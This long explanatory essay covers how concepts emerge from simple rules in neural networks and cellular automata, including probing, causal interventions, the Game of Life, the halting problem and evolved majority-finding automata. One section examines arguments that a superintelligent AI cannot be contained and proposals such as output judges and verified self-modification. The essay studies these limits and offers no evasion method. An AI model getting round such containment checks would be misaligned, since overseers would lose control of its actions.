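# How concepts emerge from simple rules, and why they are hard to find inside the system

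## What a designer specifies and what forms on its own

In Isaac Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s, every robot obeys a law that begins "A robot may not injure a human being". For the law to work, the robot's brain must represent injury, and the plots often depend on what that representation covers. For example, a robot that puts powder in a meal breaks no law if it does not know that the powder is poison. The builders of artificial neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image recognition, do not write in a representation of injury. They write one short rule for how simple units respond to each other and another for how the connections between the units change, then run both on a very large number of examples. The resulting network can learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, although harm appears in neither rule. This result is relevant both to the study of emergence,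 which deals with how organised behaviour arises from simple parts, and to interpretability, which deals with what goes on inside trained networks, including where a concept such as harm might be.

### The two rules

A unit in a neural network receives numbers from other units. It multiplies each by a weight (a stored number for that connection), adds up the products, and passes the total through a fixed function called the nonlinearity. One common nonlinearity keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs of 1 and 3 and weights of 2 and −0.5, the total is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the unit outputs 0.5. If the second input rises to 5, the total falls to −0.5 and the unit outputs 0. Without the nonlinearity, a stack of many layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The units' outputs for a particular input are called the network's activations. They vary with the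 input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

The second rule sets the weights. The builder picks a loss L, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. Training starts from random weights and then, after each handful of examples, changes every weight like this:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

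The gradient, ∂L/∂w, is the rate at which the loss would rise if that one weight rose slightly. The builder chooses the learning rate η, a small number. Each weight therefore moves a little in whichever direction lowers the loss, a procedure called gradient descent.

A network with one input x, one hidden unit h and one output y can show the kind of update that large models apply to billions of weights. Let x = 2 and let the first weight w be 0.5, so that h = 1. Let the second weight v be 3, so that y = 3 (the output unit here has no nonlinearity). Suppose the right answer is 1 and the loss is ½(y − 1)², which is 2. The gradient for v is the output error (2) times the activity of h (1), which is 2. The gradient for w is the output error (2) times the weight v that it passes back through (3) times the input (2), which is 12. With a learning rate η of 0.01, v falls to 2.98 and w to 0.38. On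 the next run h is 0.76, y is about 2.26, and the loss drops to about 0.80.

A rule is local if a unit changes using only its own state and the states of the few units it connects to. Gradient descent is only partly local. The change in each weight is a product of two numbers found at that connection, the activity on its input side and an error signal on its output side. These are 2 and 6 for w, and 1 and 2 for v. But the 6 is the output's error multiplied by v, a weight at a different connection. In a network of a hundred layers, a unit's error signal depends on the right answer and on the weights all the way from that unit to the output. Backpropagation computes this signal by starting at the output and working back layer by layer. Each step uses only neighbouring quantities, but the signal that reaches a unit contains information about the network as a whole.

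Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, does not use that signal. A connection strengthens when the two units it joins are active together, for instance by η times the product of their activities. In the small network above, this adds 0.02 to w and 0.03 to v. The output rises to about 3.15, further from the right answer, because the rule has no term for the right answer. Hebbian learning is fully local, and it learns which things occur together.

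The builder also decides how to lay out the units, which loss to use and which examples to train on. The examples matter for any claim that "nobody wrote" a concept. A language model gets its material on harm from human writing, which is full of injuries, threats and warnings, but nobody writes the arrangement of weights that uses this material.

### Emergence, in two senses

In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, the computer designer W. Daniel Hillis (1988) illustrates emergence with the snowflake. Its symmetry follows from the local rules by which water molecules interact, the same rules that produce whirlpools and boiling, but the connection is far from obvious. Emergence in this sense is organisation of the whole that follows from the rules of the parts but is not stated in them. It does not require learning. In a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all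 update by one shared local rule, the organisation forms while the system runs.

Machine-learning researchers also call an ability emergent when small models lack it and larger ones suddenly have it. Evidence that test scores rise more smoothly with model size would refute that claim. Neither sense implies the other. A network with a few hundred weights can contain a computation that nobody wrote, and a skill that improves steadily with size may also be one that nobody wrote.

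### What it takes to find a concept

Suppose a language model reads a story in which someone takes out a key, the only item in a chest, and then continues the story as though the chest were empty. Something inside the model may represent the fact that the chest is empty. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) investigates whether one can recover from a model's activations that "the chest is empty" is true and "the chest contains the key" is false.

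A concept often corresponds to a direction, which is a sum of activations, each multiplied by a fixed number. With multipliers of 0.6, −0.8 and 0, for example, activations of 2, 0.25 and 5 give 1.2 − 0.2 + 0 = 1, and activations of 1, 2 and 5 give 0.6 − 1.6 + 0 = −1. If the sum is positive in stories where the chest is empty and negative in stories where it isn't, the direction tracks emptiness, even if no single activation does.

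A linear probe is a simple classifier that finds such multipliers. A researcher collects activations from many stories and labels each story "empty" or "not empty". The researcher then fits the multipliers and a threshold that best separate the two groups, and tests them on stories not used in the fitting. Some researchers use a shallow neural network as the probe instead.

A successful probe proves less than one might think. The usual measure of what it detects is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

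I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If half the chests are empty, H is 1 bit. A reading whose sign is always right removes all of it, and one that is right nine times in ten (equally often for full and for empty chests) removes about 0.53 bits. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a language model's activations carry the same amount of information about a grammatical property as the original sentence does. This measure therefore can't distinguish a network that has worked something out from one that has only passed the sentence along. The paper concludes that researchers should always use the most powerful probe available. Researchers who still use linear probes are testing something narrower, whether the information is in a form that the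 next layer, which also begins with a weighted sum, could easily read.

The working notes *Probes and Validity* rank claims about probes by strength. The weakest is that a probe, which is a trained readout, recovers a property better than some baseline. A stronger claim is that the probe does better on the real labels than on a matched control, such as labels assigned to words at random, since a probe that scores well on random labels is memorising. The strongest is that editing the activations along the probe's direction changes what the model does.

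That last test is a causal intervention, in which researchers change an internal state and check whether behaviour changes as the proposed explanation predicts. Steering does this by adding a direction to the activations. In the example, a story with a full chest gave activations of 1, 2 and 5 and a reading of −1. Adding twice the direction changes the activations to 2.2, 0.4 and 5, and the reading to +1. If the direction represents emptiness, the model should now write that the heroine lifts the lid and finds nothing, but it should still describe the chest as oak if it was oak before. A large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a network, so a changed output is weak evidence unless it matches the specific prediction and a random push of the same size fails to produce it. Even then, steering shows only that the network responds to the added direction. Researchers can test whether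 the network relies on that direction in normal operation by removing it.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three tests for whether such a state counts as a representation of a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property. Probes provide evidence on the first test, and interventions on the second.

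An example from the philosopher Cameron Yetman shows why the second is needed. A printed map of Toronto carries information about the streets and about which ink the printing works had in stock. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that the map represents only the streets, because nobody's navigation depends on the ink. His account sets four conditions for a system's state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. "Robust" means that the behaviour survives small changes in circumstances.

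The contested test for representation is whether a state can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire but is never mistaken about it. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's view, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so, which leaves no room for error. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* adds that a language model that continues a text with a falsehood may be predicting the text very well, so we need some other standard for saying that a state inside it has gone wrong, and mutual information doesn't provide one. Yetman drops the requirement for a different reason, which is that misrepresentation need not lead to failure. A map that is right about the highways and wrong about every other road still works well for a driver who keeps to the highways.

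This seems a fair objection to a definition, but it would be a mistake to stop looking for errors because of it, since errors help distinguish between rival readings of a state. Most stories about empty chests use the word "empty" somewhere nearby, so a state that tracks the word will look like one that tracks the chest. A story in which the word doesn't match the chest's contents can distinguish the two. If the state then reads "empty" for a full chest, and the model continues as if the chest were empty, the investigator has learned something that correct readings alone would not have shown. The investigator still sets the standard of correctness, so the philosophical problem remains.

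### The argument

With these terms in hand, the case for having to search a system for its concepts runs as follows.

1. The builder writes only the rules by which units respond and change, and chooses a layout, a loss and some examples.
2. Whatever concepts the system comes to handle form while it trains or runs.
3. A concept that forms in this way need not sit in any one part of the system, and need not coincide with a concept that people have a word for.
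4. So the builder's program does not reveal where a concept is, or whether it is there at all, and investigators have to find out by experiment.

Designers choose how much of a network to specify by hand. Builders of early neural networks often set the weights themselves, and according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), it was then clear how the weights related to the network's abilities. Nobody knows how to set the weights by hand for a network that can hold a conversation. A builder can attach a separate classifier with an output labelled "harm", which puts the label in a known place, but the classifier still learns from examples what makes that output rise.

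One objection to the second premise is that nothing worth calling a concept forms, because the network is a huge look-up table that pairs inputs with memorised outputs. Yetman replies that a look-up table cannot go beyond its entries. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, has no answer for 13 × 12. He cites an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), who gave a language model sixty examples of numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked for names from another part. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time. They then reassigned codes to colours in a way that preserved the relations between the colours but made the individual pairs unlikely to occur in any training text, and the model scored 36%. When they scrambled the pairs at random, it scored 13%. Memorised pairs cannot easily explain why the score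 held up under the orderly reassignment but fell under the random one. Still, a score of about a third is modest, and Yetman grants that behavioural tests like this one do not strictly diagnose what is going on inside the network.

Hillis gives an everyday example of the third premise, the error-correcting memory of an ordinary computer, which spreads each item of data over many chips so that an engineer can remove any one chip without losing anything. Such memory stores slightly less than the plain kind, and engineers understand its limits well. Parts and functions rarely match one to one in brains either, and *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) applies this lesson to the study of neural networks. Language models store many concepts in overlapping sets of neurons. These concepts need not match human words, because training rewards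 whatever lowers the loss. An internal distinction that agrees with "harmful" on nearly all the training examples will do as well as the concept of harm itself, even if the two differ on other examples.

Anyone with a network's weights can record every multiplication that leads from an input to an output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this record the "straightforward explanation" and points out that it always exists and even amounts to a formal proof that the input yields the output. But it is almost useless for understanding the network, because it is enormous and contains no concepts. So even though every step is visible, researchers have to search for a shorter description, in terms of what the network learned, that still predicts what the network will do.

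### Turing, Braitenberg and Hillis

Alan Turing anticipated much of this before anyone had trained a network of any size. Turing (1950) suggested programming something like a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He expected that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, he said the programmer aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. He also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. He resolved this apparent paradox by saying that the rules that change are more limited ones, valid only for a while. In a modern network, the update formula is the permanent rule, and it changes the weights.

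Elsewhere in the same paper, Turing described a program that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He knew how it worked because he had written it, but he defied anyone else to learn enough from its replies to predict its answers to numbers they hadn't tried.

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg stated that asymmetry as a law of "uphill analysis and downhill invention" in his book *Vehicles* (1984). One of his imaginary vehicles has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back. If each sensor is wired to the motor on its own side, a lamp on the left speeds up the left motor, so the vehicle swings right, away from the light. If the wires are crossed, it turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer. Onlookers would call the first vehicle a coward and the second aggressive, and they would probably imagine far more machinery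 than two wires. *Braitenberg Vehicles*, by a programmer who built a simulator of them, explains that guessing a structure from behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that behaves. In his review of the book, *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, Shalizi takes this as an encouraging hint that nature's own mechanisms may be less complicated than they look from outside. Later vehicles learn through an imaginary wire that conducts better the more often the elements at its two ends are active together. This is Hebb's rule, and it lets the vehicles acquire associations that their builder never wired in.

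Braitenberg's law fits trained networks imperfectly. Investigators can read and change every number in a network, so they can do more than observe it from outside. But the inventor of a vehicle has its wiring diagram and also knows what each wire is for. Gradient descent produces only the equivalent of the diagram, so a trained network has no designer who can explain its connections.

Hillis thought the idea that intelligence might simply emerge from enough connected neurons appealed to people because it suggested they could build a thinking machine without having to understand thought. But the concept of emergence does not help a builder decide what to connect to what, or understand why the result would work. Hillis's own example was a simulation of evolution he had written, in which a population of sorting programs became very efficient over tens of thousands of generations. He did not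 understand in detail how the programs worked, and if the simulation had failed he would have had little idea how to fix it.

The first half of the objection is somewhat weaker now, because engineers have built very capable networks while understanding little of what forms in them. But they did it with a particular learning rule and a lot of trial and error. The word "emergence" didn't help them, which was Hillis's point. The second half still holds, because calling a concept emergent means only that nobody wrote it, and researchers still have to explain it one system at a time.

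For each system, we need to establish what the designer specified, what concept or computation formed, and how investigators found it and checked the finding. Checking is easiest when investigators have a reference structure, an independently known account of the concept. The rules of a board game provide one, since they determine which squares are occupied after any sequence of moves, but there is no agreed account of this kind for the concept of harm.

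## The Game of Life and its relatives: knowing the rule without knowing what it will do

The British mathematician John Conway introduced the Game of Life in 1970. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at the same time. To specify a cellular automaton, a designer chooses the grid, the states a cell can take, which cells count as neighbours, and a table that gives a cell's next state for every combination of its current state and its neighbours' states. Life uses an infinite grid of squares. Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours, the cells that touch it at a side or corner. A live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead at the next step. Life involves no chance and no training, so the rule and the starting pattern determine everything that follows.

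### Gliders, gates and computers

The pattern below, called a glider, has five live cells, shown as #.

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At step 0 the top cell and the cell at the left end of the bottom row each have only one live neighbour, so they die. Two dead cells, one just above that left end and one just below the middle of the row, each have exactly three live neighbours, so they become live. In each of the next three steps, two more cells die and two become live. By step 4 the original shape is back, one square lower and one square further right.

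No cell has moved, since cells only switch on and off, and nothing in the rule refers to movement or shapes. Conway's colleague Richard Guy noticed the glider, which Conway had not designed, while the group was following how another small pattern developed. But anyone who has the concept of a glider can predict that after 400 steps it will be 100 squares down and 100 to the right, if nothing gets in its way, without working out the steps between.

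Gliders can also carry signals. Bill Gosper found a "gun", a pattern that returns to its own shape every 30 steps and releases a glider each time. In a regular stream, a glider can stand for 1 and a gap for 0. Two gliders that meet in the right way destroy each other, and this is enough to build logic gates:

- **NOT.** Aim a gun's steady stream across an input stream A. Where A has a glider, the two destroy each other and leave a gap. Where A has a gap, the gun's glider gets through. The gun's stream now carries the opposite of A.
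- **AND.** Send that reversed stream across another input, B. A glider in B survives only where the reversed stream has a gap, which is where A had a glider. What remains of B is "A and B".

These gates are enough to build any logical circuit. By combining them with patterns that serve as memory, Life enthusiasts have built universal computers, which can run any program supplied as part of the starting pattern. A glider in the AND gate, unlike one crossing an empty sheet, passes all three of Harding's tests for a representation. It carries a bit, the rest of the circuit uses that bit, and the bit can be wrong, because a stray glider that drifted into the stream would count as a 1 that nobody had sent.

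A one-dimensional cellular automaton can also be universal. An elementary cellular automaton is a single row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbors. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so each rule is a table with eight entries, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight outputs, from the entry for 111 down to the entry for 000, as a binary number. The rule with outputs 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 is therefore Rule 110. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal if it starts on a particular repeating background.

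### Why no procedure can predict every pattern

Life can run any program, so a general method for predicting Life would also predict what any program will do. The argument that no such method exists has three steps.

1. A mechanical recipe turns any program and its input into a Life pattern that runs the program. The builder can add a part that fires a glider across a chosen empty square if the program ever finishes.
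2. No procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. Suppose one did, and call it H. Write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would finish if given its own text. D then does the opposite: it loops for ever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. Now give D its own text. Whichever answer H gives about D is wrong. This is Turing's halting problem.
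3. Suppose someone could decide, for every Life pattern, whether a glider will ever cross the chosen square. They could turn any program into a pattern and find out whether it finishes, which step 2 rules out.

The same argument works for any event that a builder can attach to the end of a computation. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice generalised it to every property that concerns only what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose a program that runs for ever without an answer lacks the property, and some program G has it. For any program P, we can build a new program that runs P first and then does whatever G does. The new program has the property if P finishes and lacks it otherwise, so a test for the property would solve the halting problem. If the endless program has the property, the same proof works with a G that lacks it.

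Many questions fall outside these results. Rice's theorem concerns behaviour, and Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that structural properties remain decidable, such as whether a machine has at most 100 internal states. Questions with a time limit are decidable too. We can find out whether a glider crosses the square within a thousand steps by running the thousand steps. Without a time limit, an observer who keeps watching will eventually see any crossing that happens, but may never be able to confirm that none will.

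### The argument about harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to harm. They asked whether a procedure Harm(R, D) could decide, for any program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm humans. Their proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs an arbitrary program T on an input I, in isolation from the world, and then executes the instruction HarmHumans. HaltHarm harms people if and only if T finishes, so a working Harm procedure would solve the halting problem. Assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input, they concluded that no algorithm can contain it, in the sense of blocking its harmful runs and allowing all the others. The Max Planck Society's press release made a much broader claim in its headline, *We wouldn’t be able to control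 superintelligent machines*.

The proof does not depend on what harm is, because HarmHumans is a ready-made instruction. If we replace it with one that prints a comma, the same proof shows that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever print a comma. So the theorem provides no evidence about how hard it is to define harm or to find a representation of harm in a network.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that engineers do not need to check arbitrary programs. It gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, which is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

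Life shows that this objection is incomplete. Life is one particular rule, yet the question about its starting patterns is undecidable because the patterns can contain any program. One particular AI system that ran any program it received would have the same problem, and Alfonseca and colleagues assumed a system of this kind. CSER also makes the better objection that nobody has to build an AI system that way.

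Alfonseca and colleagues had considered restricted designs and rejected them. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified, works for limited classes of program, such as those used in train scheduling. They argued that a superintelligence would fall outside these classes because its builders would write it in a general-purpose language and connect it to the whole world. But general-purpose languages allow unpredictable programs without requiring them, and programmers also use these languages to write software with provable properties, including an operating system. The theorem does not settle whether a system could be restricted enough to check and still do what people want from a superintelligence, which is an open engineering question. The paper also allows for approximate checking, with an error rate that can be arbitrarily small but never zero.

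The paper's illustration, the busy beaver, has since become a good example of what people can decide without a general procedure. A Turing machine is a minimal computer with a fixed list of internal states and an endless tape. Among machines with the same number of states, a "busy beaver" is one that does the most before it stops. In 2021, about 40 five-state machines were unresolved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled all 181,385,789 five-state machines that needed to be considered, with a computer-checked proof. The longest run among the machines that stop takes 47,176,870 steps.

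The collaboration wrote separate deciding programs for large families of machines. Most of these programs search for a simple set of configurations that includes every one the machine reaches, that the machine can't leave, and that contains no halting configuration. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs, and one of them begins to repeat itself only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. Among six-state machines, the collaboration has already found some that it believes are mathematically hard. A known 25-state machine stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem from 1742, is false. But these are arbitrary machines, which nobody designed to be easy to check.

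Neural networks with a fixed number of layers are easier in one respect, because they do a fixed amount of arithmetic and always finish. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, note that one could in principle check such a network on every input. There are 2^L possible inputs of L bits, so for a message of 100 characters at 8 bits each, the number of cases has 241 digits. They therefore propose building systems from parts with proven properties, or adding a judge, a program that examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. This works for any model that always finishes, but someone still has to write the judge, and a judge of harm would require an agreed account of harm, which we lack.

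The guarantee is also easy to lose. The same researchers warned in an earlier preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), that a language model that always finishes can become part of an agent that may never finish, if a program keeps feeding the model's output back to it. Limiting the number of rounds restores the guarantee. Gumbau Mezquita adds that a certificate for one system need not hold after that system modifies itself, and proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next modification. This applies Rice's theorem to modifications, and designers can again restrict what they allow. They could, for example, accept only modifications that come with a proof a computer can check. Gumbau Mezquita regards such measures as sacrifices, for instance of generality. That seems right, but designers must then decide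 how much generality to give up for safety, and the theorem does not measure the loss.

### What the table reveals

Even without a general procedure, people can learn a lot about a single rule by studying it. Rules 18 and 30 both produce patterns that look random.

| Left, middle, right | Rule 30: next state | Rule 18: next state | Rule 18: shortest condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 0 | #1# |
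| 110 | 0 | 0 | #1# |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1#1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | #1# |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | #1# |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 001 |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0#0 |

Rule 18 has a regular background in which every second cell is 0, and its patterns look random because of the other cells. In a row that reads 0 a 0 b 0 c 0, where each letter is 0 or 1, every lettered cell has a 0 on both sides. It becomes 0, because 000 and 010 both give 0. The cell between a and b becomes 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they are the same. The next row therefore also has a 0 in every second cell, shifted by one place. Where two shifted copies of the background meet, the fault between them wanders along the row. In some automata such faults, known as particles, carry information. Nobody has found a regular background for Rule 30.

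In 1997, James Hanson and James Crutchfield reconstructed the background of Rule 18 by analysing the patterns it produced. In *How Local Rules Generate Emergent Structure in Cellular Automata* (2026), Pita tried to work in the other direction, from the table to the patterns. He began with prime implicants, the shortest conditions that still guarantee an output. In the last column of the table, # marks a cell whose state makes no difference. For example, #1# means that if the middle cell is 1, the next state is 0 whatever its neighbours are.

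Two adjacent cells and the neighbours on either side form a window of four cells. Each of the two middle cells is an input to both cells' updates. Pita calls a compatible pair of conditions for the two updates a tile. The tile is coupled if both conditions need the state of the same cell, and decoupled otherwise. In the window 0110, the left update uses 011 and the right update uses 110. Both match #1#, so each update needs only its own cell, and the tile is decoupled. In the window 0100, the left update again needs only its own cell, which is 1. The right update matches 100 and needs all three of its cells, including that 1, so the tile is coupled.

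For Rule 18, this procedure gives five decoupled windows out of sixteen: 0000, 0110, 0111, 1110 and 1111. The other eleven are coupled. Rule 30 has twelve coupled windows. In the other four, some cells have two equally short conditions, and whether the window is coupled depends on the choice between them.

The 256 rules fall into 88 classes if mirror images and swaps of 0 and 1 count as the same. Pita then simulated one rule from each class, using 50 random starts with 101 cells and 200 steps, and ignored the first 50 steps of each run. Decoupled pairs tended to be more common in the simulations of rules with more decoupled windows in their tables. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rank the rules in the same order, was 0.89.

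Part of that correlation follows from how the two quantities are defined. If all sixteen windows were equally common, a rule with five decoupled windows would have exactly 5/16 of its pairs decoupled. The 22 classes with no decoupled windows could not have produced any decoupled pairs, and the nine classes with sixteen could have produced only decoupled pairs. Among the 46 classes that Pita considered the best candidates for emergent decoupled regions, the correlation was 0.83. The share of decoupled pairs also depends heavily on which windows occur. Four rules with at least two decoupled windows produced no decoupled pairs after the early steps, while two rules with only one such window had more than 30%.

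Decoupled regions also differ from the regular background. In a trial run of Rule 18, 26.1% of pairs were decoupled, nearly all of them in the window 0000. The background alone would produce about this share, because a quarter of its windows are 0000 if its free cells are 0 half the time. Most of the background therefore counts as coupled.

Pita also built a small machine that strings tiles together along a row. For Rule 18, the machine has a repeating cycle that it lacks for Rule 30, and this cycle requires every second cell to be 1. He then derives the known background by replacing each required 1 with the 0 that the rule outputs. This step is unconvincing, because a row with a 1 in every second place becomes all 0s in one step. The direct argument from the table explains the background better.

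The method does not predict whether a rule will settle down, repeat or look chaotic. Rule 110, which is universal, has no decoupled windows, just like Rule 30. The method also uses only one row at a time, so it misses regularities that appear only over time, such as the background of Rule 54, which repeats every two steps. So far it covers only elementary automata, which do not include Life.

### Structure for an observer with limited computing power

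It is still a puzzle what anyone learns by watching an automaton whose rule they already know. Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure of information, is the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A program that produces the millionth step of a Life pattern needs only the rule, the starting pattern and the number 1,000,000. By this measure, running the pattern creates almost no new information, however many gliders appear.

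*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who could simulate every cell and would have no use for the concept of a glider. An observer with less computing power would do better to learn what kinds of object appear and how they behave. The paper therefore considers only models that run within a fixed limit on computation, and selects the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model itself and whatever it fails to predict. Epiplexity is the information in the model, and time-bounded entropy is the unpredicted part.

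A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a network on the data and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 5 to 2 bits per example over 1,000 examples, the area is ½ × 3 × 1,000 = 1,500 bits. For random digits, the area is zero because the loss never falls. For one simple pattern repeated, the area is small because the loss falls almost at once. The area is large when the loss keeps falling over many examples.

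Epiplexity depends on the observer. A good pseudorandom generator is a short program, but its output is all entropy and no structure to an observer who has realistic computing time and doesn't know the secret starting number. With the starting number, the same output is completely predictable. In Life, an observer with limited computing time could find both entropy and structure, since some of the detail takes too much computation to predict while the gliders are worth learning.

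This clarifies the claim that a simple rule can create concepts, because what counts as learnable structure depends on how much computation an observer can do. Finzi and colleagues present epiplexity as a measure of how much structure a model has absorbed, but they do not claim that the structure will be useful for any particular task. A high epiplexity for a network trained on Life would be consistent with the network having learned about gliders, but it would not identify the weights or activations involved.

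## Cellular automata evolved to find a majority

In *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das began with a task and had a computer search for a rule that would perform it, whereas Conway had a rule and had to find out what it could do. Their automaton is a ring of 149 cells, each of which starts as 0 or 1 at random. In the task, known as density classification, all the cells should end as 1 if more than half of them start as 1, and otherwise all should end as 0. They have 298 steps to get there, and even one cell in the wrong state at the end counts as a failure.

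An ordinary program could count the 1s, and so could a single artificial neuron with an equal weight on each of the 149 cells and a suitable threshold. But no part of the automaton is connected to all the cells. At each step, a cell's next state depends only on the current states of seven cells: itself and its three nearest neighbours on each side. A rule is a table of 2⁷ = 128 output bits, one for each combination of seven states, and every cell uses the same table.

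### Why local voting scores zero

The obvious rule sets each cell to the majority state of the seven cells in its neighbourhood. In tests on 10,000 random rings, this rule never produced the right final state, because any run of four equal cells is permanent. Each cell in the run has the other three in its neighbourhood, so at least four of the seven states match its own and it never changes. A random ring of 149 cells nearly always contains a run of four 0s and a run of four 1s, and such a ring can never become uniform.

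The voting rule fails partly because of how the cells are connected. *Non-trivial automata networks do exist that solve the global majority problem* (2026) reports families of other connection patterns on which the same rule solves the task. Mathematicians have proved that no single two-state rule with a fixed neighbourhood gives the right answer for every start on rings of every size. However, Fukś found that two rules used in sequence always give the right answer. Rule 184 runs for about half as many steps as there are cells, followed by Rule 232, which is voting among three cells. Something outside the automaton has to count the steps and switch the rules.

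Crutchfield and colleagues wanted a single rule that could find the majority using the smallest possible neighbourhood. None of the 256 elementary rules, which use three-cell neighbourhoods, scored above about 0.5, the same as guessing. The best five-cell rule from 300 searches scored 0.58, so they chose seven-cell neighbourhoods.

### A search over rule tables

There are 2¹²⁸ possible tables (about 3 × 10³⁸), far too many to try, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It works as follows.

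1. Generate 100 random tables.
2. Run each table on 100 new rings and record the fraction it classifies correctly.
3. Keep the best 20 tables unchanged.
4. Make 80 new tables. Each one copies its entries up to a random point from one of the best 20 and the rest from another. Then flip each entry with a probability of 0.016, which comes to about two flips per table.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after 100 generations.

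The rings in step 2 ranged from almost no 1s to almost all 1s, so many were easy to classify. For the final tests, the researchers in effect tossed a fair coin for each cell. This gives rings with nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s, which are the hardest to classify.

The procedure rewards only the final state of the ring, not patterns, boundaries or communication between distant cells. The researchers ran it 300 times and found three kinds of strategy. The table gives scores for typical examples, with local voting for comparison.

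| Rule | Runs that found this kind | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local voting | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Default | 11 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Block-expanding | 280 | 0.656 | 0.523 | 0.504 |
| Particle, best example | 9 | 0.775 | 0.740 | 0.728 |
| Particle, second example | (same 9) | 0.766 | 0.687 | 0.641 |

A default rule turns almost every ring into the same state, all 0s for instance, and is right half the time. The block-expanding rule in the table turns the ring into all 1s unless the starting state contains a run of about eight or more 0s, in which case the 0s spread until they fill the ring. Long runs of 0s are more common when 0s are in the majority, so the rule uses a long run as a proxy for a majority of 0s. Block-expanding rules typically scored about 0.9 on the varied rings used in the search.

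This stand-in for the majority stops working in longer rings. A run of at least eight 0s occurs by chance in about a quarter of random rings of 149 cells, but in about 86% of random rings of 999 cells. Such a run is therefore very weak evidence about the majority in the longer rings, and the rule's score falls to the level of guessing. The search had selected for a feature that correlated with the majority at one ring size, and the scores at that size alone would not have shown how the rule worked.

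The particle rules keep most of their score when the ring grows, so they must work differently. *Syntactic Autonomy* distinguishes rules that use only local information from rules like these, which use signals that combine information from distant parts of the ring. Someone had to find these signals to establish that they exist.

### Finding the domains and removing them

The best particle rule, written in hexadecimal, is 0504058605000F77037755877BFFB77F. This string specifies the rule completely, but it is almost no help in understanding how the rule works. The researchers instead studied a picture of the rule running, with the ring drawn as a horizontal line of black and white cells and each new step on the line below. Within roughly ten steps, the random start becomes large regions of three kinds: all 0s, all 1s, and a checkerboard of alternating 0s and 1s.

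Their method of analysis, computational mechanics, had earlier exposed Rule 18's hidden background. It looks for regular domains. A domain is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, that looks the same wherever in the region one starts, and that the rule always turns into more of the same pattern. The checkerboard is a regular domain. The rule table turns the centre of 0101010 into 0 and the centre of 1010101 into 1, so every cell flips and the result is again a checkerboard.

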